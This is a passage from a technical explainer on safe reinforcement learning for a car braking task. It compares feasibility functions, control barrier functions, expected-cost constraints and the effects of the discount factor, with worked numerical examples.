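Yu and colleagues likewise state in general terms that the safest action is necessary only at the boundary of the region, and that elsewhere the policy can optimise for reward. A policy that always minimised $F^*$ would brake fully from any distance.

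### What the three functions measure

The functions agree on which states are safe under a policy, but the worst violation also measures the safety margin. From the 6 m start it is −0.5, because a 0.5 m gap is left at the end, and from 20 m it would be −14.5. The summed cost and $\gamma^N$ are zero at every state in the policy's feasible region, so they don't distinguish a stop with plenty of room from one with very little. Yang and colleagues consider the worst violation the better choice when the constraint is a continuous quantity such as distance.

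Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that the maximum violation depends only on the worst moment. If a car has drifted 1 m over the edge of the road, its maximum violation is 1 m whether it steers back at once or continues along the verge. Minimising the maximum therefore does not favour returning to the road. Outside the feasible region, Ganai and colleagues instead minimise a discounted sum of violations, which keeps growing for as long as the car stays off the road.

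The function $\gamma^N$ has the opposite weakness. It depends only on when the first violation happens, so a light touch and a severe crash at the same step get the same value. Hao and colleagues generalise it by replacing the yes-or-no cost $c$ with a score $q$ between 0 and 1 that rises with the size of the violation. Their recursion, $F=q+\gamma(1-q)F'$, has the same structure as the one for $\gamma^N$. They prove that $F$ is zero exactly on the policy's feasible region, but their program uses a smooth approximation that is slightly above zero even in safe states, so they set the boundary at a small positive value.

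### Control barrier functions

Engineers can use the functions above to work out which states are safe from a policy's future, or they can start by choosing a set of states in which the car can certainly remain. A set is control invariant if, from every state in it, some action keeps the car in the set. If every state in the set also satisfies $h\le0$, a car that starts inside can stay safe for ever by checking only that each action keeps it in the set at the next step.

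A control barrier function $B$ describes such a set as the states where $B\le0$. Yang and colleagues give two conditions for discrete time steps. First, $B$ must be positive wherever $h$ is positive, so that the set contains no unsafe states. Second, from every state some action must satisfy

$$B(s')-B(s)\le-\alpha(B(s)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function and $\alpha(B)$ is never larger in size than $B$ itself. In the braking experiments, $\alpha(B)$ is simply $0.1B$, so the condition becomes $B(s')\le0.9\,B(s)$. If $B$ is −10 now, it may be at most −9 at the next step. The car can use up a tenth of its remaining margin per step, so it can approach the edge of the set but not cross it.

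The constraint function itself usually fails the second condition. If we set $B=h=-d$ and substitute in the dynamics, the condition becomes $v\le d$. The braking force does not appear because it changes the speed at the next step and the distance only at the step after that. No action satisfies the condition for a car travelling at 20 m/s from 15 m away, or even 19 m away. A barrier function for this task therefore has to include the speed.

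Yang and colleagues use $B=-d+kv^2$, where $k$ reflects how hard the designer assumes the car can brake. For a deceleration $b$, the matching value is $k=1/(2b)$. For the actual limit $a_{\text{brk}}=-10$ m/s², this gives $k=-1/(2a_{\text{brk}})=0.05$, and $B$ is then identical to $F^*$. (The paper prints the formula as $-1/2\cdot a_{\text{brk}}$, which would give 5 if read literally.)

With $k=0.5$, the function treats the car as if it could brake at only 1 m/s². The set is still safe but far too small, requiring 50 m at 10 m/s and 200 m at 20 m/s, ten times the true stopping distance. The gentle stop from 20 m at 10 m/s, which had the best return among the safe policies compared earlier, starts outside this set, so a controller with this barrier could not use it. Yu and colleagues criticise barrier functions fixed in advance for reducing performance in this way, since a larger region is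 more likely to contain the best trajectories.

Choosing $k$ too small is worse. At $k=0.02$, the set would include a car 2 m away at 10 m/s, which cannot stop. Such a $B$ is not a barrier function, but one can tell only by checking the second condition. Yang and colleagues chose the factor 0.1 by trial and did not verify the condition for it. In the 0.1-second model, full braking raises $-d+v^2/20$ by 0.05 at each step, so no action meets the condition within half a metre of the boundary. The error is small here because the stopping distance is known, but it would be harder to notice in a system with no formula for comparison.

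Finding a good barrier function is therefore the main difficulty. Ganai and colleagues note that there is no systematic method for nonlinear systems in general. Yang and colleagues recommend the approach for small systems with known dynamics, where its guarantee can be proved and some loss of performance is acceptable. *Viscosity CBFs* (Hirsch, Fisac and Herbert, 2025) shows that barrier functions and reachability are closely related, although they developed separately. It extends barrier functions to include those with kinks, where the derivative doesn't exist, and proves that this wider class contains exactly the functions that guarantee both that the system stays in the set and that it approaches the set's edge smoothly.

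### Predictive controllers on the braking task

Yang and colleagues tested these constraints with a model predictive controller that minimised the undiscounted sum of $a^2$ over the next ten steps. They ran it from every state on a grid of distances and speeds and recorded which starting states led to a crash.

In the first tests, the controller checked $h\le0$ for a limited number of steps. When this number was small, cars that started inside the maximum feasible region crashed. To explain these crashes, the table gives the shortest distance, calculated from the model, at which a car braking as hard as it can passes the check.

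| Steps checked | Passes at 10 m/s from | Passes at 20 m/s from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 m | 3.9 m |
| 5 | 4.0 m | 9.0 m |
| 10 | 5.5 m | 15.5 m |
| All | 5.5 m | 21 m |

A short check accepts some states from which a violation is already unavoidable, such as 4 m at 10 m/s with five steps. It also lets the controller leave safe states for unsafe ones. The five-step planner described earlier does this by coasting until it is too late to stop, even if it starts further back. Yang and colleagues prove that when a constraint already weaker than the full list is weakened further, the set of states that pass it grows or stays the same, while the set of states that remain safe under every permitted choice shrinks or stays the same.

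With ten steps, both sets almost matched the maximum feasible region in the tests. Ten steps of 0.1 seconds are exactly enough to stop from 10 m/s, so the result does not hold at higher speeds. At 20 m/s, ten steps of coasting cover 20 m, so the controller coasts until the car has less than the 21 m it needs to stop.

With the barrier constraint, by contrast, the controller stayed safe from the same states where it could satisfy the constraint, for every value of $k$ tested. This region matched the maximum region at $k=0.05$ but was much smaller at $k=0.5$. A car that held its speed for a while at $k=0.05$ braked immediately at $k=0.5$. Requiring $F^*\le0$ now and at the next step also gave the maximum region.

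Two controllers with the same region can still drive differently. At $k=0.05$, the barrier condition allows a car at 10 m/s to coast only while it is at least 15 m away, because coasting any closer would use up more than a tenth of the margin. The constraint built from $F^*$ allows the car to coast until it is 6 m away. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that the barrier controller was more cautious. That caution could increase the return in this task, because a car that waits until the last moment has to brake at the full 10 m/s², which the reward penalises most.

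The tests also included a safety index, a hand-built function similar to a barrier. One version requires roughly $\sqrt d\ge0.12+0.23v$, and its region matched the maximum. Another requires $d^2\ge0.12+5v$, and its region was not invariant. At 10 m/s, a car 7.1 m away just satisfies this second condition, but even full braking takes it to 6.1 m at 9 m/s, which violates it. The car can still stop from there, but the controller's problem no longer has a solution.

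In a second task, a unicycle with four state variables had to steer around a circular obstacle. Yang and colleagues had no formula for $F^*$, so they trained a neural network to approximate it alongside the policy. The learned region was much larger than the one from a hand-designed barrier and close to the one from a predictive controller that checked the constraint many steps ahead. Some unicycles that started outside the barrier's region still got past the obstacle, so the barrier had excluded usable states.

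### Larger states, other drivers and chance

The standard way to compute $F^*$ exactly is to store its value on a grid of states. With 100 values for each variable, the braking task needs 10,000 grid points. The highway controller described at the start, with its 30 inputs, would need $10^{60}$. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate the function, but this gives up the guarantee. Hao and colleagues compared their learned boundary with the true one in the braking task and found it accurate over most of the state space, with larger errors where the car had seldom been during training. This is a problem because a policy that learns to avoid danger will gather little experience near it. *Safe Score Matching* also warns that its learned version is not a safety guarantee by itself. According to Yang and colleagues, methods that formally verify such networks often scale poorly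 too.

A state can also be feasible under each constraint alone even if no policy satisfies them all. For example, a car may be able to avoid an obstacle by swerving, or avoid skidding by steering gently, but not do both at once. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, deal with this case on slippery roads. They combine the distance to the obstacle and the stability of the chassis into one $h$, using a smooth version of the maximum, before working out which states are lost. A state is lost if some disturbance, such as an uneven road, would lead to a violation within a fixed period whatever the controls do. They estimate the set of lost states from recordings of real vehicles driven at their limits.

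The region also depends on how other drivers are assumed to behave, and it is smaller when the assumed behaviour is more dangerous. *DualShield* (2026) treats an encounter as a game in which the other vehicle responds to the car's moves in the most dangerous way it can. The car is safe only if it can still avoid a collision. The calculation is slow, but it uses positions relative to the car, so engineers can do it once in advance and the car can look up the answer on the road.

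Chance turns feasibility from a yes-or-no question into a probability. Suppose a car is 25 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, on a road that gives full braking with probability 99% but is wet, allowing only 5 m/s², with probability 1%. The best policy stops in 20 m on the dry road and needs 40 m on the wet one, so the probability of a violation is 1% even if the car brakes at once. Ganai and colleagues compute this probability, $\phi$, with a recursion much like the one for the worst violation:

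$$\phi(s)=\max\left\{c(s),\;\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s')\right]\right\}$$

A strict definition would count only states with $\phi=0$ as feasible, so the car would have to start braking 40 m away on every road that might be wet. Ganai and colleagues consider this too conservative, since in random environments even the best policy often has some chance of a violation. They use the probability $\phi$ to decide how much weight the policy gives in each state to reward and to reducing violations.

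## How does a constraint on every state differ from a limit on expected cost?

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the default model in safe reinforcement learning, limits the average amount of harm over many trips instead of forbidding harm in every state. Alongside the reward, a CMDP has a cost $c$, which scores the harm at each step, and a budget $C_{\max}$ for the expected total:

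$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i r(s_{t+i},a_{t+i})\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}c(s_{t+i})\right]\le C_{\max}$$

The expected cost is an average over starting states and all randomness along the trajectory. Many versions discount the costs as well as the rewards. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven kinds of safety constraint and list far more algorithms for a limit on expected cost than for any other. They say it is popular because the expected cost has the same structure as the return, so the same methods can handle both.

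### Meeting the budget by crashing in emergencies

Suppose that in the braking task the first violation has a cost of 1 and ends the trip. The total cost of a trip is then 0 or 1, so its expected value is the probability of a violation. *Assured RL* (2020) uses this equality to compute that probability step by step. A limit of 0.01 on expected cost allows one crash per hundred trips on average.

In this example, 99% of trips start 20 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s. The other 1% start at the same speed but only 5.5 m away, as if something had just fallen onto the road. Full braking is the only way to avoid a crash from 5.5 m, and its return is −956. The table compares three policies, with steady braking for stops from 20 m.

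| Policy | Average return | Crashes per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Always stop | −220.4 | 0 |
| Coast on a few of the trips that start at 20 m | −218.3 | 1 |
| Coast on every trip that starts at 5.5 m | −210.9 | 1 |

The per-state constraint accepts only the policy that always stops. The CMDP accepts all three, and the best is the one that never brakes in an emergency. The reward penalises hard braking most, so a policy gains the most return by using its budget on the trips that need hard braking, and all the resulting crashes are avoidable.

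### A budget of zero

If costs are never negative, a budget of exactly zero rules out such policies. Suppose the car has a one-in-a-million chance of violating the constraint at some step. If a violation has a cost of 1, that step adds a millionth to the expected total, and no other step can cancel it. The total is therefore zero only if the probability of a violation is zero at every step. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) also notes that strictly meeting a zero limit in expectation is equivalent to safety in every state. The equivalence fails if costs can be negative. If the cost were $h$ itself, five metres of clearance on one trip would cancel five metres of overshoot on another.

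The equivalence holds for the exact expected cost, but training algorithms estimate that cost from sampled trips. If a policy crashes once in 10,000 trips on average, a batch of 1,000 trips contains no crash about 90% of the time. The policy's estimated cost is then zero, the same as for a policy that never crashes.

He and colleagues tested two standard algorithms, constrained policy optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must avoid hazards. With a limit of 0.5, the average cost per run fell to 0.5, but with a limit of zero, neither algorithm eliminated violations, even after training had settled. The costs oscillated around the limit during training. Costs below 0.5 can offset costs above it, but no cost can fall below zero to offset a violation.

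PPO-Lagrangian has another difficulty when the cost limit is zero. It multiplies the cost by a weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, and subtracts the result from the reward. The weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Because costs are never negative, with a limit of zero the weight can never fall, even if a few unlucky runs have pushed it too high.

He and colleagues tried two remedies:

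- They set the limit below zero. CPO came close to zero violations at −0.1 and reached zero at −1, but its reward fell sharply. No policy can have a negative cost, so CPO stopped considering the reward and worked only on the constraint. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero.
- They charged a cost for every step that brought the robot closer to the nearest hazard. PPO-Lagrangian ended with almost no violations and a good reward. CPO soon stopped violating the constraint but again lost reward.

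The improvement from the second remedy suggests that the all-or-nothing cost is part of the problem, because it gives the algorithm no information until a violation happens. He and colleagues then used an automated search to find an additional cost function, with which both algorithms reached zero violations and kept a comparable reward. Because this result comes from a finite number of test runs, it doesn't prove that the probability of a violation is zero.

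### What "at every step" means when outcomes are random

When the dynamics are random, the same policy starting from the same state can be safe on one trip and unsafe on the next, so "$h\le0$ at every step" can mean several things. In the table, $c$ is a non-negative cost, $w$ is a limit on it, and $\delta$ is a small probability.

| Requirement | Condition | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty at every step | $P[h(s_i)\le0\text{ for all }i]=1$ | No violation with positive probability |
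| High probability over the trip | $P[h(s_i)\le0\text{ for all }i]\ge1-\delta$ | Violations of any severity on a fraction $\delta$ of trips |
| Expected worst step | $\mathbb{E}[\max_i c(s_i)]\le w$ | Frequent mild violations or rare severe ones |
| Expected cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}[c(s_i)]\le w$ for every $i$ | Violations on many trips, if they fall on different steps |
| Expected total | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_i c(s_i)]\le C_{\max}$ | Violations anywhere, if the average stays within the budget |

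The state-wise CMDP, as Zhao and colleagues define it in their survey, imposes the strictest of these requirements. Wachi and colleagues call this kind of constraint "almost surely instantaneous" and include a version whose limit changes over time, as a speed limit does during a drive.

A limit on probability has to specify the period it covers. If a car has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a violation at each step, independently of the others, its chance of at least one violation in a minute of 600 steps is 45%. A limit for the whole trip, called a joint chance constraint, avoids this problem but is hard to solve directly. Wachi and colleagues describe a common substitute, which limits the expected number of unsafe steps. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never higher than this number, so limiting the number also limits the probability. However, the substitute can be much stricter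 than necessary. If 1% of trips go over the edge of the road for ten steps each, the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1, ten times the probability of a violation.

In *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) use "state-wise CMDP" to mean a limit on the expected cost at each step, which is weaker than the survey's definition. To avoid handling a separate constraint for every step, they instead limit the expected cost of the worst step, in what they call a maximum Markov decision process.

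The method turns the maximum cost into a sum. The state includes the highest cost so far, and each step adds only the amount by which its cost exceeds that value. For costs of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the added amounts are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.3, which sum to the maximum of 0.8. Algorithms designed for expected sums can then be adapted to the problem.

The new constraint is presented as a rewriting of the old one, but it is stricter because it limits the expected value of a trip's worst cost rather than the expected cost at each step. Suppose half of all trips have a cost of 1 at the first step only, and the other half at the second step only. The expected cost is 0.5 at each of the two steps, but the expected worst cost is 1. The error is on the safe side, since any policy that meets the new constraint also meets the old one with the same limit. If the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise,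 the expected worst cost is the probability that a trip contains a violation, so the new constraint becomes the joint chance constraint.

Another option is to apply the budget to every trip. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require the accumulated cost to stay within the budget at all times, with probability one. Their example is fuel, since a car "cannot run on expected or future gas". Because refuelling counts as a negative cost, they check the total at every step, not just at the end. Forbidding certain states is the special case with a budget of zero and a cost of 1 for entering any of them.

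Wachi and colleagues show that a budget for the total cost of every trip can be rewritten as a constraint on each step. The state must include the remaining budget, and no step may cost more than that. If the budget is 3 and 2 has been used, the next step may cost at most 1. The stop-sign constraint used the same technique.

### When certainty is impossible

The strictest requirement has no solution if disturbances can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that in the braking task a random disturbance changes the car's speed at every step, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. Even a car standing still 1 m from the obstacle is not certain to be safe, because a forward disturbance of more than 10 m/s would carry it through the obstacle at the next step, before braking could have any effect. A disturbance that large is more than 100 standard deviations, and its probability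 has more than 2,000 zeros after the decimal point but is not zero. From 20 m, the disturbance would have to exceed 200 m/s, which also has a positive probability. The same holds at any distance, so no state is feasible and the maximum feasible region is empty.

Over an infinite horizon, a violation eventually occurs with probability 1 if its chance is at least some fixed $\varepsilon>0$ at every step, because the chance of avoiding one for $N$ steps is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. At one in a billion per 0.1-second step, half of all cars would have a violation within about 2.2 years of continuous driving. A requirement to avoid violations with probability $1-\delta$ therefore needs a trip of limited length, and Wachi and colleagues define it over a fixed number of steps.

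Real disturbances are not normally distributed out to 100 standard deviations, and no gust of wind accelerates a parked car to 10 m/s. An engineer can assume a bound, such as 0.5 m/s per step, and require the constraint to hold for every disturbance within it. The problem then has solutions again, and the remaining risk is that a real disturbance exceeds the bound. Koopman and colleagues' objection to worst cases that hold only with some probability applies to such a bound. The engineer can instead accept a violation probability above zero and state it openly.

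### Randomised policies

A limit on expected cost can make it worthwhile for a policy to act randomly. Suppose every trip in the braking task starts 20 m away at 10 m/s, with a budget of 0.01 crashes per trip. A deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, crashes on every trip or on none, so it must always stop to meet the budget. With steady braking, its return is −213. A policy that coasts on a random 1% of trips and stops on the rest also meets the budget, with a return of −210.9. The optimal policy uses the entire budget this way, so two identical approaches to the same obstacle can end differently because of the policy's random choice.

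McMahan and Zhu cite Altman's book for the general result that a limit on expected cost never requires a policy to remember the past if the policy may randomise. The amount of randomness can be small, since according to *Constrained discounted dynamic programming*, the number of constraints limits how much some optimal policies need to randomise over any trajectory.

When a constraint must hold with certainty, randomising never increases the best achievable return. Every action a policy might draw has to be safe, so the policy can always take the one that leads to the highest return. McMahan and Zhu prove this for their budgets, provided the policy tracks how much of the budget it has used.

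### The best action can depend on the starting point

Reinforcement learning relies on Bellman's principle, which holds that an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it reaches. Dynamic programming uses this principle to compute one best value for each state, regardless of how the car got there. Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that limits on expected frequencies can make this principle fail. Chong, Miller and Adaska work through his example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011).

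A process starts in state $x$, and the expected share of time it spends in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. With probability 1/2, it moves to a branch with no choices, where it spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches state $y$, where the controller chooses between two actions. Action $a$ earns \$10 per step with at most 5% of time in bad states, and action $b$ earns \$20 per step with 10% of time in bad states.

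- Starting from $x$, action $b$ gives an average of 15%, which is over the limit, so the controller must choose $a$.
- Starting from $y$, action $b$ gives 10%, which is within the limit, so the controller should choose $b$.

The best action in $y$ depends on where the process started. A controller that reached $y$ from $x$ gives up \$10 per step because of a branch it has already avoided.

Conversely, a limit on expected cost can permit bad outcomes in rare situations, because they hardly change the average. Chong and colleagues describe a person who might win the lottery and who limits the expected share of time spent broke to 30%. If the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the best plan after a win is to squander all the money. The same weakness allowed the braking policy to coast in every emergency.

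Chong and colleagues restore a form of Bellman's principle by adjusting the limit along the way. When the controller arrives at $y$ from $x$, the remaining limit is 5%, and $a$ is the best action under that limit. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) handles Haviv's example similarly, with a quantity called "risk-to-go".

Haviv proposed requiring the limit to hold on every possible path, which removes the dependence on the starting point. In his example, however, no policy can meet this requirement, because the process enters the 20% branch half the time whatever the controller does. Chong and colleagues conclude that constraints should cover only the consequences of decisions. RSS assigns responsibility between drivers in a similar way.

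### Why dynamic programming still works with a per-state constraint

A constraint on every state only removes actions. If $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of actions that keep the car in the maximum feasible region with certainty, the best return from a feasible state satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\left\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\right\}.$$

This is the ordinary dynamic programming equation with fewer available actions. In the braking task, a car 6 m away at 10 m/s has the same available actions whether it started 20 m or 200 m away, so one policy is optimal from every feasible starting state.

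In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) prove that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, the policies that meet their constraint are exactly those that give zero probability to certain actions. According to *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), a program can learn to identify these actions independently of the reward. A designer who changes the penalty for hard braking therefore need not work out again which actions are safe.

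A positive budget that every trip must respect is harder to handle than a budget of zero. Castellano and colleagues give an example in which going left earns a reward but causes one unit of damage, while going right ends the trip. With a budget of three units, the best policy goes left three times and then right. A policy that doesn't count the damage has to go right immediately. Adding the damage count to the state makes dynamic programming work again, but it can enormously increase the number of states. McMahan and Zhu show that the problem is NP-hard even with one state and two actions, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. With a budget of zero, the policy doesn't need to count damage, because a single unit already breaks the constraint.

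### Budgets for a whole fleet

The strongest argument for a limit on expected cost is that some risk will remain and somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. For a fleet making 10 million trips a year, a budget of one expected crash per million trips allows ten expected crashes a year. This total is correct even if the trips are not independent, as when a storm affects many cars at once, because expected values still add. The operator can compare it with the number of crashes expected from human drivers on the same trips. The cost can also reflect severity, so that a scraped bumper uses less of the budget than an injury.

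If test drives are independent and equally risky, about 3 million without a crash are enough to show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below a target of one per million trips, but no number of trips can show that the probability of a crash is zero.

Wachi and colleagues point out that expectation-based constraints concern "averaged" safety, while constraints that hold with certainty usually give more safety and less reward. McMahan and Zhu object that a policy's good average does not help whoever is harmed on a particular trip. A limit on the average also does not determine who bears the risk. A fleet could meet the limit while driving less safely on streets where slowing down for pedestrians causes the most delay.

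Chong and colleagues suggest imposing separate expected limits on the different parts of a process, which would prevent some of this. In the braking example, a limit of one crash per hundred emergencies would rule out the policy that coasts through every emergency. It would still allow a policy to concentrate its crashes on the hardest emergencies, so the categories might need to be finer. If every state has its own limit, the requirement becomes $\phi(s)\le\delta$, where $\phi$ is the violation probability that Ganai and colleagues compute. At $\delta=0$, this is again the constraint on every state.

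## What does the discount factor change?

In the constrained problem, the discount factor γ applies to the rewards but not to the constraint. The set of safe policies is therefore the same for every γ, and γ affects only which of them has the highest return. In practice, most learning programs also discount the costs or the feasibility function they train, and γ can then change which states appear safe.

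### Why the objective needs it

Besides keeping an endless sum of rewards finite, discounting makes the best policy easier to compute. A standard method, value iteration, starts with a guess $V$ of the best return from each state and repeatedly updates it:

$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\left\{r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')\right\}$$

Suppose two guesses of the value function differ by at most 100 in any state. After one update they differ by at most $100\gamma$, because the rewards are the same for both and $\gamma$ multiplies the part that differs. An update that shrinks differences this way is called a contraction. If $\gamma<1$, repeated updates lead every starting guess to the same answer, but at $\gamma=1$ the difference may stay at 100 forever.

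The discount factor can also be interpreted as the probability that the drive continues after each step. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) uses this interpretation to derive its method. The car collects the reward $i$ steps ahead only if the drive lasts that long, which has probability $\gamma^i$, so the discounted return equals the expected undiscounted return of a drive that may end after any step. At $\gamma=0.99$ with steps of 0.1 seconds, such a drive lasts 10 seconds on average.

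That average, $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, is the effective horizon. At $\gamma=0.99$, about 63% of the total weight falls within it. The table gives the effective horizon in driving time for three values of $\gamma$, with steps of 0.1 seconds.

| γ | Effective horizon | Time for a reward's weight to halve | Weight of a reward 30 s ahead | Updates to cut an error to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 s | 0.66 s | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 44 |
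| 0.99 | 10 s | 6.9 s | 0.049 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 100 s | 69 s | 0.74 | 4,603 |

A longer horizon makes the calculation slower, which is one reason not to set $\gamma$ as close to 1 as possible. But a short horizon can change what the car does. Suppose overtaking a truck reduces the reward by 5 now and adds 0.1 per step for the next 100 steps. The gain totals 10 without discounting, 6.3 at $\gamma=0.99$ and 1 at $\gamma=0.9$, so a car trained at 0.9 stays behind the truck.

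### Three safe ways to brake

The braking task shows how γ affects driving even when every policy compared is safe. A car is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m from the obstacle. It needs only about 20 m to stop, so safe policies can spread out the braking in different ways. Treating time as continuous gives a simple formula for the best way to brake.

Let $b(t)$ be the braking at time $t$, in m/s². The car has to lose all its speed and travel no more than 60 m, so

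$$\int b(t)\,dt=20,\qquad \int t\,b(t)\,dt\le60 .$$

The second integral is the distance travelled, because each metre per second of speed that the car loses at time $t$ has already carried it $t$ metres. The aim is to minimise $\int e^{-\rho t}b(t)^2\,dt$, where $\rho=-\ln\gamma/(0.1\text{ s})$ is the discount rate per second.

A little extra braking at time $t$ adds to the first integral by the same amount whenever it happens, and to the second in proportion to $t$. At the optimum, the extra penalty for that braking, $2e^{-\rho t}b(t)$, must therefore follow a straight line in $t$. The car stops braking when the line reaches zero, at a time $T$. With $a=-b$, the best acceleration is

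$$a(t)=-c\,(T-t)\,e^{\rho t},$$

and the two conditions determine $c$ and $T$. Without discounting, they become $cT^2/2=20$ and $cT^3/6=60$, which give $T=9$ s and $c\approx0.49$. For the other two rows of the table, they have to be solved numerically.

| γ | Braking at the start | Hardest braking | Time to stop | Speed with 2 m to go | Undiscounted total of $a^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 m/s² | 4.4 m/s², at the start | 9.0 s | 2.1 m/s | 59 |
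| 0.99 | 3.8 m/s² | 3.8 m/s², at the start | 7.9 s | 2.5 m/s | 60 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 m/s² | 8.1 m/s², after 3.8 s | 4.7 s | 5.4 m/s | 114 |

All three cars stop exactly at the obstacle and satisfy $h\le0$ throughout. At $\gamma=0.99$ the braking is close to the undiscounted optimum. At $\gamma=0.9$ the car barely brakes at first and then brakes very hard, because a penalty 3.8 seconds ahead has less than 2% of the weight of the same penalty now. The passengers feel the later braking in full, and the total undiscounted braking penalty is nearly twice that of the undiscounted optimum.

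Late braking also leaves less room for error. At 2 m from the obstacle, the car trained at $\gamma=0.9$ needs 1.5 m to stop on a dry road. If the road turns out to be wet and allows only 5 m/s² of braking, the car needs 3 m and hits the obstacle. The car trained without discounting is moving at 2.1 m/s at that point and could stop on the wet road in under half a metre.

These figures depend on the step length as well as on $\gamma$. Keeping $\gamma=0.99$ but shortening the step from 0.1 to 0.01 seconds has nearly the same effect as lowering $\gamma$ to 0.9, because $0.99^{10}$ is about 0.904. To keep the same driving behaviour, the designer would have to raise $\gamma$ to 0.999.

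### Discounted costs make later violations cheaper

Unlike the constraint $h(s)\le0$, a limit on discounted cost gives less weight to later violations. Suppose each step in violation has a cost of 1 and the discounted total must not exceed 0.05. At $\gamma=0.99$, a single violation 300 steps ahead adds $0.99^{300}=0.049$, so the policy stays within the limit even though it is certain to violate the constraint in 30 seconds (at 0.1 seconds per step). If the violation continues forever once it begins, its discounted total is 100 times larger, but the limit still allows it if it begins at least about 76 seconds ahead.

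A policy can therefore meet such a budget by postponing a violation instead of preventing it. Discounting weakens a collision penalty in the reward in the same way. The policy above passes if the program checks the budget only at the start of the trip. But if the program applies the same budget afresh from every state the car reaches, the policy fails as soon as the violation is 298 steps away. The budget then works like a look-ahead of about 30 seconds, which is ample in the braking task but may be too short for dangers that take longer to avoid.

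Ganai and colleagues prove that the discounted total of violations is zero only for a policy that never violates the constraint, so in theory discounting does not weaken the constraint when the budget is zero.

Their method also minimises this sum from states where a violation is unavoidable, so γ matters again there. Suppose a car has left the road, and driving along the verge has a cost of 1 per step. Returning means crossing a ditch, at a cost of 5 per step for ten steps. At $\gamma=0.9$, staying on the verge for ever has a discounted cost of 10 and returning has a cost of 33, so the car stays off the road. At $\gamma=0.99$ the costs are 100 and 48, so the car returns. The switch happens at about $\gamma=0.978$. Ganai and colleagues prove that in a deterministic system, the best policy returns to the feasible region if it can, provided γ is above a threshold that depends on the problem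 and may be close to 1.

### The discounted safety recursion

The recursion for the worst future violation, $F=\max(h,F')$, has more than one solution, so it is not a contraction. A learning algorithm that starts from a bad guess may therefore never correct it.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discounted version to solve this problem. With positive $h$ meaning a violation, it reads

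$$F(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),F(s')\}.$$

Discounting can be interpreted as a probability $1-\gamma$ that the drive ends at the current step, in which case only the present $h$ counts; otherwise, the future counts too. With discounting, each update multiplies the difference between any two guesses by at most $\gamma$, so there is only one solution, and standard reinforcement learning methods can find it from recorded transitions. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true worst violation.

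For any γ below 1, however, the solution can have the wrong sign. Suppose that $h$ is −1 until an unavoidable violation, then +1 for ever. Once the violation has begun, $F=1$. One step earlier, $F=-(1-\gamma)+\gamma=2\gamma-1$. Each further step back multiplies $F+1$ by γ, so $k$ steps before the violation

$$F=2\gamma^k-1 .$$

The true worst violation is +1 at each of these steps, but at $\gamma=0.99$, $F$ is negative whenever the violation is more than 68 steps (about 6.8 seconds) away. At $\gamma=0.9$, it is negative from seven steps away. This happens because discounting gives too much weight to the present margin and too little to the later violation. If $h$ started at −10 instead of −1, $F$ at $\gamma=0.99$ would be positive only if the violation were within 9 steps.

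In the braking task, the error shortens the apparent stopping distance. Under full braking, $h=-d$ rises at every step until the car stops. The recursion then gives $F=D_\gamma-d$, where $D_\gamma$ is the sum of the distances the car covers in each step of the stop, with the $k$th distance multiplied by $\gamma^k$. At $\gamma=1$, $D_\gamma$ is the true stopping distance. A smaller $\gamma$ gives less weight to the distance covered in later steps. The table gives the distance beyond which a state appears safe.

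| Speed | True stopping distance | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5.5 m | 5.5 m | 5.3 m | 3.7 m |
| 20 m/s | 21.0 m | 20.8 m | 19.5 m | 10.9 m |
| 30 m/s | 46.5 m | 46.0 m | 41.9 m | 19.2 m |

A car 42 m from the obstacle at 30 m/s appears just safe at $\gamma=0.99$, but even with full braking it reaches the obstacle at about 9 m/s. In this task, the error always makes the car look safer than it is, and it grows with speed because a faster car takes more steps to stop.

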